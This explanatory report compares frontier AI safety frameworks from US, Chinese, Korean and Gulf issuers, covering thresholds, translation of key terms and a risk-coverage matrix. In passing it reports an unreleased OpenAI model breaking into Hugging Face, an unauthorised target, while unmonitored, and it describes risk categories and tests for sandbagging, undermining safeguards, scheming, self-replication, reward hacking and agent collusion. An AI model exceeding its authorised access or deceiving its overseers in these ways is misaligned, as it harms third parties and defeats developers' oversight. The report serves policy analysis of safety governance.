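# How Chinese, Gulf, Korean and US frontier AI safety frameworks compare in content

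## What frontier safety frameworks are and which ones can be compared

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle the most severe harms its models could cause. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The framework covers harms as severe as those from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down. The developer names the risks it watches for, describes how capable a model must be before each risk becomes serious, commits to safeguards at that point, and states who makes the decision.

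Companies use different names for these documents. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists preferred OpenAI's term, arguing that "responsible scaling" assumes developers will keep scaling.

### The if-then logic

A developer cannot know two years ahead what its models will be able to do, so it makes conditional promises. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place before work continues.

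For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyberattack risk, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.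 Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

That summer OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, although no threshold had triggered the pause. It cited the evidence about Astra and an incident during testing in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The if-then logic works on dangers that someone has described in advance and built a test for.

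In a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explained that some evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as manual testing by experts, and makes an overall judgement. Where it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it, as it did with Astra in August.

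### Where the frameworks came from

In 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, promising to publish their own frameworks, and four more signed later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

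The twelve documents follow the logic to different extents. METR looked for nine elements in each. All twelve had safeguards on deployment, and eleven had measures to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Only nine had capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA documents have no capability thresholds, so they include safeguards without stating what level of model ability triggers them.

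The halting conditions have also weakened since METR counted them. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that assesses AI companies twice a year, concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

### The documents compared

Developers revise their frameworks often, so even a six-month-old comparison may describe provisions that no longer apply. When METR made its comparison in December 2025, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's was at 3.0. By 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, they were at 3.2 and 3.1. Meta had also issued a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework. METR had found only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in Meta's earlier Frontier AI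 Framework, but the new one also covers loss of control. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table below uses the versions in place on 3 June 2026.

Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have two documents each for legal reasons. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to do something similar. Anthropic addresses these demands in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose on 28 May, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The Future of Life Institute's table of framework versions omits OpenAI's second document, which was published a few days before the cut-off.

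The paired documents from OpenAI and Anthropic differ in content. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's compliance document includes cyber offence among its risks, but that the Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for it. Someone who read only one document from either company could report a provision as missing when the other document contains it.

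OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, has the least settled status. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI put it more mildly that day, writing "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", and said the aim was to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may mean a third version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate text. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards by stage,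 from research through internal use to public release. None of these posts is a new version of the Preparedness Framework, so Version 2, of April 2025, remains the text to compare. OpenAI applied that version to Astra, but the company's practice has moved some way past it.

The comparison also includes frameworks from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a South Korean internet company. G42's summary page describes thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, four levels each of deployment and security measures, and a governance board to oversee them. The page has no date or version number, but METR included the document in its December 2025 list. Naver's AI Safety Framework covers loss of control and misuse.

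The Chinese material consists of three documents. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the institute framework) as a model for developers to adopt. Chinese companies signed a set of safety pledges (the industry commitments) through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, as the publisher of the commitments and dates the latest text to July 2025. The third document is the AI Safety Governance Framework (the TC260 framework) from TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI.

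TC260 has revised its framework about once a year. The first version appeared in September 2024. The second followed during National Cybersecurity Week in 2025, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered it on 23 September. Most English-language commentary is about the two earlier versions.

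| Issuer | Document | Type | Version | Date | Language | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Company framework | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | English | Self-imposed |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Company compliance document | None given | March 2026 | English | Written to meet legal duties |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Company framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | English | Self-imposed |
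| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Company compliance document | None given | 28 May 2026 | English | Written to meet legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Company framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | English | Self-imposed |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Company framework | 2 | 7 April 2026 | English | Self-imposed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Company framework | None given | 20 August 2025 | English | Self-imposed |
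| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Company framework | None given | By December 2025 | English | Self-imposed |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Company framework | None given | By December 2025 | Korean and English | Self-imposed |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Institute's model for developers | 1.0 (first edition) | July 2025 | Chinese and English | None; developers may adopt it |
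| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Safety commitments | Industry pledge | Updated text | December 2024, updated July 2025 | Chinese | Voluntary |
| TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | State guidance | 3.0 | September 2026 | Chinese | Non-binding |

The company frameworks were originally self-imposed, but California's law now gives some of them legal weight. A large developer that publishes a framework under the statute must comply with it.

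### Developers without a published framework

The table includes no Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three of China's leading model developers, had no published framework. All three have signed the industry commitments, but the Institute lists only Z.ai as a signatory of the Seoul Commitments. Z.ai is therefore the only one of the three that has broken an international promise to publish a framework. Mistral, the French developer, also signed the Seoul Commitments and has not published a framework.

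However, the same table of Seoul signatories lists Z.ai as having a published framework whose implementation is in progress. The table has no column for Mistral, which suggests that it predates the 2026 index, and for some other companies the institute relied on their own survey answers about implementation. The July 2026 index states that Z.ai has no published framework and recommends that it publish one. This finding is better supported, partly because Z.ai answered the institute's survey for that edition and could have pointed to a document.

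The finding dated 3 June 2026 is firm, but it is harder to establish whether a Chinese company has published a framework since then. Between July and the end of October 2026, the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking (when models collect rewards in training without doing the intended task) and limits on cyber offence in the Kimi models. None announced a company framework. Concordia AI follows this subject closely and would probably have given such a document a headline, but the absence of one does not prove that no framework was published.

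The comparison covers only one company in South Korea and one in the Gulf. Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research body behind the Falcon models, both promised a framework when they signed the Seoul Commitments. LG and Kakao did not sign. None of these four was on METR's December 2025 list. One of them may have published a framework in 2026, or may have a broader AI policy that METR did not count as a framework, so their absence from the table does not show that they have no safety rules.

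### Comparing different kinds of document

A company policy, an institute's template and a state guideline are different kinds of document. Each provision in Google DeepMind's framework is a public promise about its own models, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can write a stricter provision into their framework without any commercial developer having agreed to it. TC260 addresses its guideline to the whole industry and has no model of its own that it could halt.

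The lack of a halting condition therefore means different things in different frameworks. If Anthropic's has none for a certain risk, Anthropic has not promised to stop. If TC260's has none, a standards committee has not recommended stopping, but a Chinese developer could still have an unpublished internal rule. Similarly, a "red line" in the institute framework, a threshold its drafters regard as intolerable, is evidence of what Chinese safety researchers think developers should do, but not that Alibaba would do it.

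The Chinese documents still belong in the comparison because they are the nearest counterparts that exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) read the TC260 framework as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. It noted that TC260 and a second body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, issued the framework with that regulator's guidance. The industry commitments are closer to companies but much less detailed. In the passages that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories undertake to evaluate the safety and reliability of their models and to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Those passages set no threshold at which a test result would oblige a signatory to act. The institute told its graders to treat the commitments as reference material only.

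Four codes record what each document contains:

- *Present*: the issuer has written the provision down in terms specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer has met it.
- *Partial*: the issuer deals with the subject but leaves out something the provision needs in order to work. The promise in the industry commitments to assess misuse, with no threshold attached, is partial.
- *Absent*: a published document exists and the provision is not in it, as with measures to protect model weights in Naver's framework, on METR's reading.
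- *Not published*: the developer has no public framework in which to look. This is the code for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai as companies, whatever the institute framework or the TC260 framework may contain.

The last two are easy to confuse but should be kept separate, because "not published" describes what a company has disclosed. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some incident-response infrastructure and with measures against threats from internal use of its models. It also found that Alibaba divides safety work between its model team and its security team. The institute acknowledged that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice using only public information.

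"Present" means that a provision is written down, but a company may not follow it on a given day. In July 2026, OpenAI had a framework, thresholds and a monitoring programme. But Constantin reported, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

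## Finding the documents and translating their terms

An analyst needs the complete current text, preferably in its original language, before marking a provision as absent. Search engines often return a summary page, a press release or an older edition first.

### Summaries, reissues and press releases

G42 has a long summary of its framework on one web page and a two-sentence description on another page with the same title. The framework itself is a separate file behind a download button, so a program that saves web pages without following the button will keep the summary and miss the document. In the summary, G42 describes its highest level of deployment measures only as "Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models", which no outsider could check. A coder who read only the summary would mark the provision partial even if the full document is specific.

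The missing date matters because G42 sets out a rollout in phases (the first six months, the next six, and everything after a year) and promises annual transparency reports. Without a start date, nobody can tell whether a report is overdue. METR (2025) linked to G42's framework in the March 2025 edition of its survey, so G42 had published it by then. In a footnote, METR also listed IBM and Samsung as companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul Commitments, so a Samsung text is worth looking for as well.

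Naver puts its full texts online, but it is hard to tell which edition a reader has. An English press release of 17 June 2024 describes one of Naver's two risks in its opening lines as "severe disempowerment of the human species" (Naver, 2024). The framework calls the same risk "loss of control". The English web version is dated 7 August (Naver, 2024), so some English readers may have had only the release for seven weeks.

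Someone must have edited at least the cover of the English PDF of Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) in March 2026 or later, but Naver gives no revision date. The cover gives June 2024 as the initial publication date and names the company's AI Safety Center as the responsible office. According to Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), the company founded that office only in March 2026. The last page also has a Korean running header in an otherwise English file, so Naver may have translated the closing pages separately. An analyst who saved a copy in 2024 could check what else changed.

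Naver's current framework is Version 2.0, dated 7 July 2026. In it, Naver calls the 2024 text "ASF Beta", a name that does not appear in the 2024 PDFs. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, accurately reported that the new version expands the framework's scope from models to services and users. But Naver also left out the 2024 text's loss-of-control category and the case in which it will not deploy a system at all, and Version 2.0 does not explain whether the earlier provisions still apply. METR's December 2025 findings about Naver concern the 2024 text, and any description of Naver's framework as covering loss of control also refers to that text.

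Chinese institutions often publish through WeChat accounts, which foreign search engines index poorly, so the copy an analyst finds may be a repost. Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity site, reposted the current edition of the industry commitments, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), in Chinese and English, together with the announcement by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which led the work. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions working on AI safety, launched the text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A second copy, 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, appeared on the technology site IT Home four days later. It lacks a sentence in which CAICT reported praise from foreign participants, so reposts can differ from the original in small ways.

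Translated company names can also make signatories hard to find. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) lists DeepSeek among the seventeen first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), but the name "DeepSeek" does not appear in an English copy of the commitments. The company is apparently listed as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd.", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Z.ai appears as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang.

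Chinese developers may also publish safety information in a model's technical report, which a search for policies is likely to miss. For example, the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour.

### Archives and translations

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China attached an official English text of version 1.0 of the TC260 framework to its announcement of that version, and a bilingual text of version 2.0 to the later announcement. The announcement of version 3.0 is therefore the first place to look for an English edition.

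The same post shows why commentary is a poor substitute. Geopolitechs attributes three classes of risk to version 1.0 (inherent, application and derivative) and counts the electricity use of data centres as a derivative risk. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has only the first two classes and does not list electricity use as a risk. Geopolitechs seems to have applied version 2.0's classification to version 1.0.

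The official English versions aren't always close to the Chinese either. The Chinese preamble to the 2025 commitments says that self-discipline is key to gaining the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". Even CnAISDA's name changes, from a research network for "development and safety" in Chinese to an association for "Safety and Development" in English.

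AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has searchable English copies of TC260's version 1.0 and the December 2024 commitments. Its editors warn that the copies are unofficial and may lack footnotes and tables. The status field is a more serious problem. AGORA marks the Chinese pledge as enacted, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as proposed but not yet enacted, although both are voluntary pledges that companies have signed. A coder who copied the field would record a false difference in legal force. AGORA also dates TC260's framework to 1 September 2024, eight days before its release, and based its summary of the Seoul Commitments on a copy from that month, which may not show later signatories.

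The observatory's parent, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes full English translations of Chinese documents, normally with the translator's name and a link to the original. These translations are better to quote than AGORA's copies, but CSET translates only the documents it selects, and each translation covers only one edition.

Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI is useful for finding industry reports that might otherwise not reach English readers. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ding introduced his translation of a CAICT report on tests of Chinese models. He said he had read about half of the 40-page document, and he corrected an earlier issue in which he had wrongly concluded that the scope of CAICT's tests had shrunk.

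Concordia AI's briefs are probably the quickest way to learn that a document such as version 3.0 of the TC260 framework exists. But they are digests, and Concordia AI co-wrote the institute framework, so its account of that document is not independent confirmation. For vocabulary, an analyst can also consult METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which is available in English, French and simplified Chinese. The Chinese edition shows how a translator rendered the English terms, but Chinese committees may use other words.

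### The Chinese terms

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Competing translations |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | ānquán | safety; security |
| 失控 | shīkòng | loss of control; out of control |
| 可控 | kěkòng | controllable; manageable |
| 红线 | hóngxiàn | red line |
| 底线 | dǐxiàn | bottom line; minimum standard; baseline |
| 基线 | jīxiàn | baseline; reference level |
| 前沿 | qiányán | frontier; cutting-edge |
| 极端 | jíduān | extreme; extremist |
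| 灾难性 | zāinànxìng | catastrophic; disastrous |

*Anquan* covers both safety (preventing harm from a system) and security (protecting a system from attackers). In state documents it also covers control of content. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan* in a single sentence. A translator would normally write "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security", so an English reader would not see that all three use the same word. Ding writes "safety/security" instead. The Chinese title of the industry commitments uses *anquan* in both editions, but the English title changed from "Safety" in 2024 to "Security and Safety" in 2025, and the "safety teams" of Commitment I became "security and safety teams". A coder therefore can't tell from the name whether a Chinese company's *anquan* team tests models for dangerous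 capabilities or defends servers.

*Shikong* literally means "lose control", and Chinese speakers use it for cars and fires as well as AI. In the English text of version 1.0, TC260 uses "loss of control" for systems in sectors such as finance and transport that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. Western frameworks use the phrase for a different scenario, which TC260 describes as systems copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. That scenario is under a separate heading, on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", so readers who search for "loss of control" to find it will reach the wrong passage. In the December 2024 industry commitments, signatories undertook to assess "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents. The July 2025 edition does not include that phrase in English or *shikong* in Chinese, and the corresponding commitment covers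 only misuse.

*Kekong* ("controllable") is part of an official formula. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance, repeats Xi Jinping's call of October 2023 to improve the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The formula does not specify who controls what. In the CAICT tests that ChinAI covered, "controllable risk" is a grade, apparently the mildest, and means something like "manageable". One of the fifteen models received it, three were rated low risk, nine medium and two high. In industrial policy, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) means that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers for a technology. So the word *kekong* alone is not evidence of a shutdown mechanism or of human oversight.

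*Hongxian* is the easiest term to translate, because "red line" means much the same in both languages. Chinese officials use it for limits that nobody may cross, such as the minimum area of farmland. But English writers also use "red line" to paraphrase other terms. Singer describes the Seoul Commitments as centred on "redlines", but the passage the Future of Life Institute quotes from them has "thresholds" at which risks would be "intolerable". "Red line" is a defined term only in the institute framework.

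*Dixian* means a floor, the least that someone will accept. Its literal translation is "bottom line", which in English suggests profit or a final conclusion. Some translators prefer "baseline", but that is also the normal translation of *jixian*, a reference line from which people measure or build. Readers could then mistake a *dixian*, which is serious to breach, for something that may be only a starting point.

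*Qianyan*, translated as "frontier", means "front edge". In English-language frameworks, "frontier" describes the most capable models, but in the industry commitments it mostly describes new areas of use. The 2024 English text gives agents and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots) as examples of frontier applications, and the 2025 text concerns misuse in "frontier fields". CAICT blurred this distinction when it announced that the new edition added measures against "frontier AI" safety risks (前沿人工智能安全风险). An analyst who read only the announcement would expect provisions about powerful models.

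Neither *jiduan* nor *zainanxing* appears in the Chinese text of the 2025 commitments, where the nearest expression is "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). In the risk list of TC260's version 1.0, "extreme" describes harmful content that a model might produce, alongside "illegal" and "malicious". California law defines "catastrophic" by number of casualties and dollars of damage, and Anthropic has had to explain that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the word for something far more severe than its compliance framework does. Translating *zainanxing* as "catastrophic" may therefore lead readers to assume a threshold that the Chinese authorities never set.

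### Where Naver's Korean and English texts differ

Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*, 안전) and security (*boan*, 보안), so it avoids the main difficulty in translating the Chinese terms. The two language editions of the 2024 framework still differ in substance.

Naver sounds more alarmed about loss of control in the English edition of its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) than in the Korean text. In Korean, Naver defines loss of control (*tongjeryeok sangsil*, 통제력 상실) as a grave risk that humans will become unable to influence AI systems, and adds the phrase about disempowerment of the human species in brackets, in English. The English edition has only the stronger phrase. Naver also says in Korean that this risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could arise in highly advanced systems. The English edition lacks that qualification and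 refers to a concern that AI "could spiral out of human control at the pace they are advancing".

Naver's main word for misuse is *agyong* (악용), use for a bad purpose, but it also uses *onamyong* (오남용), which includes mistaken and excessive use. The English edition refers to people "deliberately manipulating these systems to catastrophic effect", but the Korean has no equivalent of "catastrophic". The Korean edition also defines the risk as independent of how advanced the system is, which the English edition omits. This definition fits METR's finding that the framework has no capability thresholds.

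Naver's example of a dangerous field differs most between the Korean and English versions. The Korean term is *saenghwahak muljil gaebal* (생화학 물질 개발), the development of biochemical substances, which becomes "biochemical weaponization" in English. The English table therefore gives weaponisation as an example of a special use case for which Naver would limit a system to authorised users, which makes little sense. The Korean version is more plausible, since a company might well restrict a biochemical research tool to qualified people. A coder using the English would record biological and chemical weapons as a named risk, but "partial" is safer given the Korean wording.

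### The "baselines" example

In the risk tolerance section of its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute quotes the industry commitments' request that companies "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Seoul Commitments' language on intolerable risk is in the next column, so the two can look like versions of the same provision.

The institute dates the Chinese commitments to July 2025, and it quotes a sentence on misuse that only that edition contains. But its wording on baselines matches the December 2024 English. The July 2025 English has "security and safety risk baselines". The Chinese in CnAISDA's bilingual text is:

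> 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线
>
> *zhǔdòng shèdìng fúhé shíjì xūqiú de ānquán fēngxiǎn jīxiàn*

Word for word, companies are to "proactively set *anquan*-risk *jixian* that fit actual needs". "Realistic" is a loose translation of "that fit actual needs", and each company apparently decides what its needs are. The rest of the phrase allows at least two translations:

1. "Proactively set limits on safety risk that fit actual needs."
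2. "Proactively set baseline requirements for managing security risk that fit actual needs."

In the first translation, a company promises to decide how much risk is too much. A coder would record the threshold as partial, because signatories promise to set a limit but the text doesn't give one. In the second, the company promises a minimum level of protection for all its systems, so a coder would record the threshold as absent and enter the phrase under safeguards.

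The grammar gives the first translation some support, because the word for risk, *fengxian*, comes directly before *jixian*, and a baseline of risk could naturally be a level of risk. The second translation fits the context better. "Security baseline" is an established term in Chinese cybersecurity, and the same sentence goes on to cover safety measures for open-source releases and risk management over a system's whole life. Singer's comparison also supports the second translation, since he treats the focus on red lines as distinguishing the Seoul text from the Chinese one. The drafters could also have written *hongxian* or *dixian* if they had wanted a line that companies must not cross.

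The second translation is therefore more likely, though the Chinese is ambiguous. Neither translation describes a level of model ability, so neither contains a capability threshold. Signatories may still deserve credit for a general promise to set a risk limit, and a coder should record that possibility in a note beside the Chinese phrase.

### A procedure for recording each document

1. **Archive the original.** Save the full file in its original language, with the web address and the date of access. Where a company offers a summary page and a download, save both and code from the download.
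2. **Quote the source term.** Where a code depends on one word, put the Chinese or Korean next to the English, so that a second reader can disagree with the translation without having to find the document again.
3. **Record the version and the translator.** Note whether the English is official, from a named translator or from an archive. If the dates conflict, record all of them: CAICT's report on AI safety governance has January 2026 on its cover but 2025 as its edition year.
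4. **Separate "absent" from "not found".** "Absent" requires a complete text without the provision. "Not found" means that a search failed, and the entry should state where the analyst searched, when, and under which company names. It becomes "not published" only with further evidence. That evidence is weaker for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which, unlike Z.ai, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

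## Which risks the frameworks cover

A framework's list of risks limits what the rest of it can do. If the list omits manipulation, for example, the developer will set no threshold for manipulation, and no test result will require a safeguard against it. The matrix below sorts the listed risks into eight categories.

The four codes have slightly different meanings here. "Present" means the issuer names the risk as one to assess or guard against. "Partial" means the issuer names only part of the risk, or treats it as a subject for research or a possible addition. "Absent" means the risk has no entry of its own, though a broader heading may cover part of it. A version number in brackets means the code is based on an earlier edition of the framework.

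| Document | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Deception and loss of control | Self-replication | Manipulation | Social and content harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent |
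| Google DeepMind | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Meta | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G42 | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Naver, 2024 text | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
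| Institute framework | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Present (2.0) | Present (2.0) | Present | Partial | Present | Present (1.0) | Present | Present |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The industry commitments have no row. Their signatories promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields" but don't divide it into categories.

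### The US companies

All five US companies list chemical and biological weapons, and all but Anthropic list cyberattacks. The lists differ on other risks. OpenAI's is the easiest to misread because it has two tiers.

OpenAI's framework lists eight risks but sets thresholds, and measures its models against them, for only three. These three, called Tracked Categories, are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The other five, called Research Categories, are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (hiding ability during a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability. OpenAI studies these risks, but because they have no thresholds, a worrying result in one of them doesn't by itself block a release.

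The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both tiers. The model used hacking skills, which OpenAI tracks, and attacked a target nobody had authorised, which is closer to undermining safeguards.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the Preparedness Framework and removed it in the second. It now deals with persuasion through its usage rules, its specification for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. The manipulation column lists OpenAI as "absent" because these measures are outside the framework.

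Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its risk domains in version 3.0 of its framework, and harmful manipulation was among the additions (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In that version, DeepMind still called its approach to misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) exploratory. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine-learning research and development, according to the Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The merger left one fewer domain heading, which a reader could mistake for a dropped risk. Combining the two makes some sense because a model that carries out research inside an AI company also has more opportunities to sabotage it.

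The "absent" entry for Anthropic under cyber applies only to its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The company's compliance framework also covers cyber risks and radiological and nuclear weapons.

The European code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company that signed the code may have to address manipulation in its compliance documents even if its main framework leaves it out, so it is worth checking those documents before reporting a gap.

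Meta's framework covers three categories of risk: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. xAI groups its risks under malicious use and loss of control. The table lists xAI's nuclear coverage as partial because xAI refers to weapons of mass destruction as a class but gives most of its detail on biological and chemical weapons.

### G42 and Naver

G42's framework sets thresholds for two risks: misuse of a model to develop biological weapons, and automated cyberattacks. It is marked "partial" in the first column because it doesn't name chemical weapons. It describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "Potential future additions for high-impact use cases".

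These two possible additions resemble OpenAI's research categories, but they commit G42 to less. OpenAI has said it will keep developing its understanding of its research categories and ways to measure them, while G42 calls its additions only "potential" and so need not make either. Autonomous operation is also broader than loss of control, since a system can work unsupervised for days and still stop when its operator tells it to.

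Naver's 2024 text names two risks, loss of control and misuse. The table rates its coverage of chemical and biological risks as partial because only the English edition mentions weaponisation. The English edition also uses the word "manipulating", but it refers to people manipulating AI systems. The manipulation column covers AI systems that manipulate people, a risk Naver doesn't list.

The Naver row describes the 2024 text because Version 2.0 omits the loss-of-control category. If Version 2.0 has fully replaced the 2024 text, the loss-of-control cell would change to "absent", and Naver would have no clear match with the US lists.

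### The institute framework

Version 1.0 of the institute framework has four broad categories: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models under three of them, leaving out accidents, in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The seven areas it assessed were:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
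- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents.

The laboratory tested 18 models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line, the framework's early-warning level, for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks, but no model crossed it for cyber offence. Persuasion is the area in which the laboratory was surest that models had reached the warning level, yet OpenAI has removed it from its framework, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI don't list it in theirs.

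The second edition of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), still lists all seven risk areas but updates only five. The two it does not update are biological and chemical risks, and collusion. The new edition therefore has no biological or chemical findings for any of its 13 models, which include two from Alibaba and one from Z.ai.

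"Uncontrolled AI research and development" also means something different from the similar phrase in US frameworks. OpenAI's category covers the danger that models accelerate AI progress beyond what people can manage. In the 2025 report, the laboratory tested whether a model appears to accept its developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones. Liu and colleagues kept that test and added "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits from its own stored memories or builds harmful tools and reuses them. They also monitored agents running on OpenClaw, an agent program, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This work is closer to deception and loss of control than to automated research. Both rows are marked "present" in the research column, but a low score on the laboratory's tests would not show that a model is below OpenAI's threshold.

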